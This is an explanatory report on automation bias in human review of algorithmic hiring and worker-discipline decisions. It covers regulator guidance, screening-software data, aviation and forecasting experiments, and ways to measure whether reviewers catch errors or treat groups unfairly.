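# Automation bias and human review of algorithmic employment decisions

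## Where people review automated decisions about workers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgment. Researchers have spent decades studying how people supervise machines in settings such as aviation, nuclear power and industrial production (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Employers and work platforms now use software to rank applicants, score interviews, and discipline or remove workers, and many laws rely on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. How many mistakes reviewers can catch depends partly on psychology, but also on at what stage they review a decision and what information they see.

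In December 2025 SHRM, the American professional association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 27% said their organisations used AI tools in recruiting. That figure includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so the share of employers that use software to screen people out is presumably lower. But the share of applicants screened by such software may well be higher than the share of employers using it, because large organisations were much more likely than small ones to use AI somewhere in their HR work.

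### From application to rejection

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers about their hiring software. The ICO's *Key findings* include the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. The example below follows a hypothetical applicant to a scheme of that size. Few employers would use every step, and the order varies.

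People make the first choices before a candidate applies. At Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, an analyst turns an employer's request into filters and search keywords, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the agency's matching process. The American vendor pymetrics had each client pick at least 50 current employees in the role. It then trained a model to distinguish those employees' results in a set of online games from the results of random other players, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) describe in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The people making these choices see a job and some criteria, and they cannot correct an error in a candidate's case because she has not applied yet.

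A job applicant first answers yes-or-no questions, which employers call "kill questions", on matters such as her right to work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application, even if no recruiter has seen it. If she passes, software scores her CV, her written answers or her performance in games, and ranks her against the other applicants. The pymetrics model scored each application from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Some clients saw the result as red, yellow or green, while others saw it as one of five tiers.

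The shortlist is the first point at which a person can affect the outcome for an individual applicant. In a typical case from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the recruiting manager has a dashboard with a colour for each candidate and a copy of each candidate's answers. The recruiters in *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted hiring, used the application materials and a "Resume Score" that measured how well a candidate's keywords matched the position. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested a laboratory version of the task. Participants had four minutes, or less than 50 seconds per résumé, to read a job description, five résumés and the AI's recommendations, and to choose three people for interview.

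Next, software may score the transcript of a video interview or conduct the interview itself. In the *Better Together* pipeline, the AI interview took place before the recruiter drew up the shortlist, and the interview report could appear alongside the résumé on the recruiter's screen. A reviewer with time and access to the transcript could check the score against what the applicant said.

Candidates ranked by software get very different amounts of human review. A hiring manager meets those near the top of the list and learns things about them that weren't in the software's data, but may sign off on the decisions about those near the bottom with a single click.

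Our applicant is rejected. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that this may happen before any recruiter can look at an application. It also tells applicants that they can contest a decision made without human involvement and ask for a person to review it. That reviewer can see her application, her score, and her own account of what went wrong, which is more than anyone could see earlier.

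### When software flags a worker

Automated decisions about people already in a job start with monitoring. Software records how fast someone works, which tasks they complete, where they are, or the tone of their calls, and compares the record with a target. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Across the six countries, 14% of managers reported that their firms had tools for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. Sanctions cover much more than dismissal, and not all of these tools use AI, so the 14% figure gives only a rough idea of how many workers could lose their jobs through an automated process.

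When the software flags a worker, a supervisor or HR officer sees the flag and may also see the figures behind it. The reviewer can ask the worker for an explanation and check for anything the figures leave out, such as a broken scanner or an agreed adjustment for a disability. Someone can also intervene at the sign-off on a dismissal, or later if the worker appeals. On a delivery or ride-hailing platform, the software may block the account first, and then nobody reviews the decision until the worker appeals. Reviewers may also lack what they need to judge the flag. In an OECD survey of managers who use algorithmic tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, 27% said they could not follow the logic of the output, and 28% said it was unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision.

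A flagged worker has one advantage over a low-ranked applicant, because a flag draws the reviewer's attention to the person at risk, while a ranking draws it to the applicants who did well and away from the rest.

### What counts as a review

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error means following a machine recommendation that is wrong, as when a manager turns down a good applicant because the dashboard shows red, or dismisses a driver because of a faulty location record. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A recruiter who lets a forged certificate through because the software raised no alert has made one. (People defer to machines for several reasons, workload and trust among them.)

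Whether a reviewer can avoid these errors depends on the kind of review. In a substantive review, the reviewer examines the case and has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. In a formal review, the reviewer approves the output without examining the case, or without being able to change the outcome. Gaube and colleagues similarly write that an overseer needs the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

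A reviewer needs both authority and diligence. A recruiter who reads every page of a file is still carrying out only a formal review if company policy forbids departing from the score. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance written before a change in UK law in February 2026, treats such a decision as solely automated even though a human went through the information. The ICO also doesn't count designing the tool as human involvement in the decision, because that work happens too long before any real decision to alter a specific outcome.

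Substantive and formal review can occur in the same hiring round. In the ICO's dashboard case, the manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager has reviewed the green candidates substantively but the red ones only formally. An employer who says that "a human reviews our decisions" may therefore be telling the truth about the people it hires but not about those it rejects. Determining which kind of review a candidate received requires finding out what the manager did in that case, which a log of clicks will not show.

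### The shortlist problem

People may review an automated decision before it takes effect (prior review) or after the affected person contests it (review on request). Prior review can stop a mistake before it harms anyone and does not depend on the applicant to complain, but in hiring it often has a large gap.

A reviewer who sees only the shortlist can remove unsuitable applicants whom the software let through, but cannot reconsider suitable ones it left out, because their applications never reach the reviewer. More training, time or skepticism about the software will not change this. Strictly speaking, the problem is not automation bias, since the reviewer has had no chance to defer to the software or disagree with it. According to an article in the National Law Review, a legal trade publication, if software ranks the candidates and the reviewer cannot get through all the résumés, the software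 has in effect chosen who is eligible.

When a position draws thousands of applications, anyone is unlikely to read the ones an algorithm does not recommend. Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from pymetrics covering about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average, or roughly a thousand for a typical position. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because nobody could review so many applications by hand. This assumption is reasonable, but they did not observe the employers' final decisions. They also cite earlier work with smaller applicant pools, in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. A low ranking therefore probably hurts an applicant's chances less when there are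 fewer applications.

Even a very accurate tool can reject suitable candidates whom a recruiter reviewing the shortlist never sees. The ICO's draft recruitment guidance gives the example of an employer with 20,000 applications and software that is 99.9% accurate, and says the software will probably eliminate 20 suitable candidates. That figure is a maximum, because it counts every error as a wrongful elimination. A recruiter who reads every shortlisted application with perfect judgment will recover none of the 20. Spot checks on the rejected applications would not do much better. If the software rejects 15,000 people, the 20 are one in 750 of them, and a reviewer who reads 100 rejected applications at random has about a one in eight chance of finding even one.

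Errors of this kind also tend to stay hidden. An employer eventually finds out that it hired the wrong person, but it never sees how a rejected applicant would have done. According to *Applied and Filtered*, Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect outcomes even for the candidates it puts forward, and its analysts do not document their keyword choices or shortlisting, so nobody can inspect them later.

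When employers share screening software, a second employer may be less likely to spot talent that the first one missed. pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent.

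Review on request can reach people whom prior review misses, but only if they ask for it. In the ICO's example, the employer tells candidates that the software rejects only those who don't meet the minimum criteria, so a rejected candidate who meets them knows that something went wrong and has grounds to ask. An applicant who gets a low "fit" score from a personality game has no such standard to check the result against. Review also needs to be quick, because a successful challenge does little for the applicant once the employer has filled the post.

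### The two jobs of human involvement in law

Many data protection laws give people special rights over solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. A decision with enough human involvement falls outside these rules. Where the rules do apply, human involvement is part of the remedy, because the affected person can ask for a human to step in.

In the UK, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out three conditions for legal safeguards to apply: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and it is solely automated. The safeguards include the right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. If a decision isn't solely automated, these rules don't apply, but general data protection law still does. The ICO says explicitly that employers may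 choose between meaningful human involvement in each decision and the safeguards.

Exempting employers from the safeguards when a person takes part in a decision is reasonable if the involvement is real. But the exemption gives an employer a reason to say that a person took part whether or not that person did anything useful, and a token review is the easiest way to support the claim. If the reviewer only clicks to approve a rejection, nobody has examined the applicant's case beforehand. Because the employer counts the click as human involvement, it also does not offer her the special right to have somebody examine the case afterwards.

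Some evidence suggests that employers do get the label wrong in this direction. The ICO's *Introduction* to its findings reports that it contacted 37 employers during 2025, most of which thought it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions covered their hiring. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making such decisions. That is not an estimate for employers in general, because the ICO had picked employers that looked likely to use these tools, and its *Recruitment rewired* describes the exercise as voluntary and not an audit or investigation. The finding does not show bad faith either, since a manager who clicks through a list of rejections may sincerely believe that this is deciding.

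The label also affects the official statistics. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is uncommon because a person usually remains involved. Given what the ICO heard from employers, that inference seems to understate how common it is, at least for hiring. Some businesses that answered no are probably in the same position as the manager with the red, amber and green dashboard.

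## Why reviewers defer, and how to measure what a review adds

A manager who approves the software's rejection of a suitable applicant may have skipped the applicant's file to save time, read it but missed the line that mattered, or read it properly and trusted the software more. More time or a better screen layout would fix only some of these failures. Researchers began to separate the possible causes when computers took over some of airline pilots' work.

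### Origins in aviation

By the mid-1990s, flight computers could fly the aircraft, calculate fuel-efficient routes and diagnose faults (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*). In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through flight scenarios where they could make omission and commission errors. The researchers defined automation bias as using the computer's cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information and thinking it through.

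People also miss things when no computer is helping them, so the researchers needed a comparison group that worked without one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five experiments, describes 80 students playing a simplified flight simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges never did.

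The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet across all 100 events, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for students without it. Software can therefore make people more accurate overall but less accurate in the cases where it fails, which are the cases a human reviewer is there to catch.

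A commission error can happen because someone never looks at the contradicting information, or looks but gives it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor averaged −0.01 and 0.04.

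Students who had both readings in front of them showed no preference for the computer, so Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they did not check the gauges. If that holds for hiring, a recruiter is most at risk when the score is on the first screen and the CV is two clicks away. But the scenarios were much easier than a recruiter's job. The students had nothing else to do and knew exactly how reliable each source was, whereas few recruiters know how often their software is right.

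Students in the car and reactor scenarios also leaned towards action when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was needed, regardless of which source indicated that it was. This preference for action can look like automation bias. A manager who suspends a driver in response to an alert may just prefer doing something to doing nothing, and might have acted on a colleague's tip too.

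### Six possible causes

Reviewers may defer to save effort. Reading a file takes time and concentration, and if the software is usually right, most of that work changes nothing. On this account deference is a choice, so reviewers should defer less when mistakes hurt them more or when checking gets easier. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites research consistent with this. It found that people are less likely to accept bad advice when a mistake would hurt them, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters' effort, a more accurate tool makes reviewers check less.

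**Divided attention.** Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brings together research on automation bias and on complacency, which is the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They then pay too little attention to the raw information, which in hiring is the application itself. A reviewer may want to check the score, and may even open the file, but still miss the line that contradicts it. Removing a competing task should help such a reviewer, while raising the stakes should do little.

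People who see a number before making an estimate tend to end up close to it, an effect called **anchoring**. A recruiter who sees a score of 62 before opening a CV may rate it near 62, even if the software recommends nothing. If anchoring is why reviewers defer, the score should have much less pull once the recruiter has written down their own rating, and it should make little difference whether the number came from software or a colleague. As Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, the recruiter's own rating can also become an anchor, and the recruiter may then stick to it when the software is right.

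**Belief in the machine's authority.** Some reviewers think that the software knows better than they do. They should defer even after reading the whole file with time to spare, and should give a rating more weight if they think a computer produced it. Seeing the software fail should weaken the effect. In Skitka's simulator, the students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. (The report's own summary of this result has it the wrong way round, but the correlations are clear.)

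Trust explains only part of why people follow an AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a trust questionnaire with how often they followed the advice, and found a correlation of 0.425. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Schoeffer and colleagues note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for relying on a machine, because time constraints and self-confidence also matter. For example, a recruiter who has to get through 200 applications by the end of the day may follow a tool they think is poor.

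**Diffused responsibility.** A reviewer may defer because they feel that someone else is responsible for the outcome. A recruiter may rely on the hiring manager to catch mistakes while the manager relies on the recruiter, and both may assume that the vendor tested the software. If this is why reviewers defer, adding a second reviewer should help little, and making one person answerable for the decision should help more.

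Skitka found some support for this. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In another experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals, although two people checking independently ought to miss much less than one. Shared responsibility would explain that, but so would divided attention, because the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

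**Time pressure.** Reviewers with less than 50 seconds per résumé, as in the laboratory task of Wilson and colleagues, can't check much, whatever they believe about the software. If time is the problem, the same reviewers should catch more errors when they have more of it. If they finish early instead, the cause is more likely to be too little effort or their beliefs about the software.

Employers can rarely separate these six causes using their own records, because a busy recruiter with a colour-coded dashboard is exposed to all of them at once. They also don't fully explain selective adherence, where reviewers follow advice that matches their stereotypes and ignore advice that doesn't. Reviewers may do this partly to save effort, since an unsurprising output gives them little reason to open the file. But which outputs surprise them depends on their beliefs about groups of people.

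### When a review reduces errors

A reviewer can also do harm by overriding the software, because the output they change may have been right. When the software is fairly accurate, most of its outputs are right.

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects) and *f* the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes). Out of every *N* outputs, the reviewer removes *c* × *p* × *N* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *p*) × *N* new ones. The review therefore reduces errors only if

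*c* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications, the software makes 100 mistakes. The reviewer corrects 30 of them and wrongly changes 45 of the 900 correct outputs.

| | Reviewer keeps the output | Reviewer changes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software was right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Software was wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The final decisions contain 115 errors, 70 that the reviewer missed and 45 that the reviewer added. Without review, there would have been 100. To an employer, the reviewer's 7.5% override rate would look like evidence of independent judgment.

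This reviewer has some skill. Someone who changed 75 outputs at random would expect to fix seven or eight mistakes and add 67 or 68, for a total of about 160 errors. The reviewer is six times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one (30% against 5%). But when the software is right nine times out of ten, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. With a catch rate of 30%, that means a false override rate below 3.3%.

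The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the software errs in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches 30% of the mistakes must wrongly change fewer than about 0.3% of the correct outputs to improve overall accuracy. For the 99.9% accurate software in the ICO's example, the limit for the same reviewer is about three in 10,000. A little carelessness, or a few strong opinions about what a CV should look like, would be enough to exceed it.

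In other words, the review helps in a yes-or-no decision if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right, which follows directly from the equations of Schoeffer and colleagues. In the example, only 30 of the 75 changes were right. When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, such as placing a candidate in one of five tiers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, and such a change should not count as a catch.

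Whether an employer with good software should tell its reviewers to leave the outputs alone depends on what kind of mistakes the software makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which nobody can spot because they follow no pattern, from systematic ones, which people may learn to recognise. If all the errors are random and the software is better than the reviewer on average, the reviewer should always accept its output. Systematic errors occur when software regularly marks down foreign qualifications, for example, or records workers as idle when their scanners are broken. A reviewer who knows about the problem can correct many of these errors while leaving most other outputs unchanged.

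The benefit of review also depends on which cases the reviewer looks at, because *p* is the share of errors among the outputs under review. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applications have borderline scores and that 40 of the software's 100 mistakes are among them. If our reviewer looks only at those applications, with the same catch rate and false override rate as before, the reviewer will fix 12 mistakes and add three, so total errors fall from 100 to 91. The 60 mistakes elsewhere remain, and the reviewer may well be less accurate on borderline cases, which are often hard for people too. Review on request may have a similar advantage. If people who contest a decision are more likely than others to have suffered a mistake, a reviewer who hears only their cases can have a higher false override rate before review adds more mistakes than it fixes.

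So far every error has counted the same, but some errors do more harm than others. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Suppose all 1,000 outputs in the table are recommendations to dismiss someone. The reviewer saves 30 people from wrongful dismissal and keeps 45 whom the employer had good grounds to dismiss. The review adds errors, but it is still worth having if wrongly dismissing one person is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly keeping one, as most people would probably say it is. The case is less clear for a hiring shortlist, because places are limited and an applicant whom the reviewer wrongly promotes may displace a better one.

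### What agreement and override rates leave out

Employers can easily count how often reviewers agree with the software, but they can't reliably infer rubber-stamping from a rate close to 100% or diligence from a lower one. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer changes 75, the final number of errors could be as low as 25, if every change corrects an error, or as high as 175, if every change introduces one.

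The range is wider for less accurate software. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow it two-thirds of the time. Those users may be right in every case or in only a third of them.

The override rate is informative when it is very low or very high. A reviewer who changes five outputs in 1,000 can have corrected at most five mistakes, so if the employer knows from other evidence that the software makes about 100, the review is missing nearly all of them. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when the override rate is more than twice the software's error rate, the review must have added more mistakes than it corrected. For software that is 90% accurate, the threshold is 20%. The reviewer could have corrected at most 100 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, so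 more than 200 changes must include over 100 bad ones. Between these extremes, the review could be useful or harmful.

An overall accuracy figure can also mislead people about what has improved. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice with or without a written explanation. The explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general, but no better at spotting its mistakes. An employer who bought such a feature to strengthen human review would see the overall score improve but catch no more errors.

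### Separating deference from lack of skill

A catch rate shows how many mistakes a reviewer let through, but not whether the software influenced the reviewer. A recruiter who approves the rejection of a good engineer may have deferred to the score, or may know nothing about engineering and would have rejected the candidate anyway.

To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed at first, because agreement at that point might be coincidence. The disagreements give two measures:

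- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which people keep their own answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Someone with perfect judgment about when to follow the AI would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always follows it scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a less informative measure, the *switch fraction*, which is the share of initial disagreements in which people change their answer to match the AI's. It counts a switch the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

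The reviewer in the table caught 30 of 100 mistakes. Suppose the reviewer had first read those 100 files without the software's output and decided 40 of them correctly. If all 30 catches came from those 40, relative self-reliance is 75%, which is fairly good. Ten mistakes survived because the reviewer gave up a correct judgment, and the other 60 survived because the reviewer never saw the problem. With training to be more sceptical of the software, this reviewer could catch at most ten more mistakes. Catching the remaining 60 would take better information or a reviewer who knows more about the job.

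Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw advice without explanations kept a correct answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only 30% of the time. Their bigger problem was deferring too little, so reviews can fail in ways other than automation bias. The reviewer in the table also errs in both directions in a single batch of applications, by accepting 70 bad outputs and changing 45 good ones.

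Researchers have not settled on one set of measures, so results from different studies are hard to compare. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and ten used an older one that compares only the advice with the final decision. The other two assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was helpful or harmful. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used simulated AI, so the results may not apply to a trained recruiter using a real product.

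Asking for a decision first also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A reviewer who has committed to an answer may look at the file more carefully than usual, or may defend that answer against good advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many workplaces people see the software's output together with the case and never record an independent judgment. Relative self-reliance may therefore be higher in a two-step experiment than among managers who see the colour before the application. An employer can measure how much the scores change decisions by having recruiters assess a random sample of applications without the scores, and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who see the scores. This comparison would not show whether the scores make the decisions better.

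### Why hiring rarely has a right answer

All these measures except the agreement, override and switch rates require knowing which outputs were wrong. In the hotel experiment, the researchers knew which reviews were fake, and in Skitka's simulator the gauges were always correct. An employer comparing 10,000 applicants for 100 places has no such standard to check the outputs against.

The most obvious gap is that the employer never sees the work of rejected applicants. To estimate the catch rate properly, the employer would have to hire some applicants whom the software rejected and see how they did, which few employers would agree to do.

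Even for the people it hires, an employer has only imperfect measures of success, such as sales figures, retention or a manager's rating. Sales depend on the territory, and people leave jobs for many reasons. A manager who knows that a new employee got a top score may rate them more generously, which makes the rating seem to confirm the score. If the manager has a prejudice that also shaped the software's training data, a biased decision will look accurate.

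It can also be unclear which decision is right. When 300 applicants could do a job well and there are 100 places, rejecting any one of the 300 is not clearly a mistake. Two experienced recruiters may disagree about a candidate because one cares more about experience and the other about potential. An employer can use a panel of experts as a benchmark, but the employer is then measuring agreement with the panel.

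Some questions in hiring and discipline do have right answers, such as whether a certificate is genuine, whether an applicant has the right to work in the country, whether an interview summary matches the transcript, and whether a driver's location record is accurate. An employer can check a random sample of such facts and calculate catch and false override rates for them. It should be careful about generalising from those rates, since a reviewer who is good at spotting forged certificates may not know whether a personality score of 0.48 is fair.

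### Measuring fairness without knowing who was suitable

An employer can find out whether a review treats groups of applicants differently without knowing which decisions were correct. It needs only the software's output, the final decision and the group for each applicant.

Say that 500 men and 500 women apply, and the software recommends 200 of the men and 150 of the women. That is 40% of the men and 30% of the women, a gap of ten percentage points. A reviewer then changes 50 outputs, adding 25 people to the shortlist and removing 25 others. Two reviewers could do this with opposite effects:

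| | Men on the shortlist | Women on the shortlist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) | 10 points |
| Reviewer A adds 25 women and removes 25 men | 175 (35%) | 175 (35%) | none |
| Reviewer B adds 25 men and removes 25 women | 225 (45%) | 125 (25%) | 20 points |

Each reviewer has an override rate of 5% and shortlists 350 people. Only the breakdown of overrides by group and direction shows that reviewer B has doubled the gap. Reviewer B's overrides fit the pattern expected from selective adherence, in which someone who believes that men suit the job better accepts the software's low scores for women and questions its low scores for men.

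A reviewer reading one file at a time cannot see this pattern, and in a handful of decisions it could easily be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the job of monitoring fairness between groups to people who look at many decisions over days or weeks. The figures should include everyone who applied, because figures covering only the applicants the reviewer saw would leave out any gap the software created by filtering people out earlier.

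A gap in selection rates doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. Choosing candidates at random would probably produce equal rates, so equal rates don't show that the decisions were good. Fairness and accuracy can also change independently. In an earlier experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues describe, people overrode more of an AI's recommendations when its explanations highlighted words associated with gender, and fewer when they highlighted only words relevant to the task. Neither kind of explanation made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

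Matched applications control for differences in qualifications. A tester sends reviewers pairs of applications with the same content and machine score but names that suggest different groups. One pair shows very little, since a reviewer with one place left has to choose somebody. But if the applications with women's names lose more often across several hundred pairs, the names are influencing the reviewers, even if nobody can say which applicants should have got the job.

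## Experiments on deference in other kinds of decision

Most of what researchers know about deference to machines comes from studies of flying, medicine, forecasting and image sorting, where an experimenter can usually tell which answers were wrong. The results conflict, with some people following a computer against plain evidence and others refusing to use one that performed better than they did. Much of the difference depends on what people had seen the computer do and whose judgment they were comparing it with.

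### A computer against accurate gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) presents the simulated flight task from Skitka's NASA report. Students with a fallible monitoring aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. Going by the reported variance, the gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

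The students also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. That figure has no comparison group, because a student without an aid cannot follow its instructions. It therefore doesn't show how many wrong buttons the students would have pressed without the aid.

On average, these students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Knowing that the aid made mistakes evidently did not lead them to check it when it made one.

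The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, by about half a standard deviation. The article's abstract says that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that experience did not protect professional pilots from deferring to automation. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit alert system falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut an engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another group's experiment, also described by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an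 engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. The questionnaire answers are a reason to be cautious about surveys of recruiters, since people can sincerely describe the right procedure without following it.

### When people reject a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people often refuse to let a good statistical model make their forecasts, which is evidence against a general habit of deferring to machines. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer. They had to predict how real MBA students had done relative to their classmates, using eight facts from each application, such as test scores, work experience and essay quality. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

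Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group saw nothing. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

In the MBA studies, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. The reported test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between having seen both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model. In three further studies, two of them about airline passenger numbers, this correlation was between 0.12 and 0.23.

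Of the 741 participants across the five studies who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model make smaller errors on average than the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same team (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. An employer should therefore be careful about treating a manager's small adjustments to scores as a sign of scrutiny, because the adjustments may only make the manager more comfortable accepting the rest of the algorithm's output.

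### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a preference in the other direction. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and then estimated again. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 153, they have given the advice a weight of 50%.

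In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, and all received the same advice. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45%, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. People also gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when 215 of them forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when 286 predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). The team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

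Preferring an algorithm to other people does not mean deferring to it too much. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's guesses. Participants would have done best to adopt it outright, but they gave it a weight of 34%.

These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also preferred the model, or had no preference, before they saw it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues reused the airline passenger task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. They found that 88% chose the model when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when the alternative was their own. People are thus most likely to reject an algorithm when they have seen it make mistakes and when the alternative is their own judgment.

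Expertise may also reduce reliance on advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same four tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. That accuracy result is weak evidence about professionals in general, because it depends on only three forecasts and the groups differed in more than expertise.

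A recruiter's position has features of both sets of experiments. Recruiters compare a score with their own professional opinion, which should make them more willing to reject the score. But they rarely see the software fail, and when they do, it has given a weak candidate a high score. A recruiter who interviews several such candidates may stop trusting the software's recommendations but still have no reason to doubt its rejections.

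Neither paper, however, studied review in the strict sense, because participants had no file to check for mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, they made one choice that covered all later forecasts, and in most of the *Algorithm appreciation* experiments, they adjusted a numerical estimate.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

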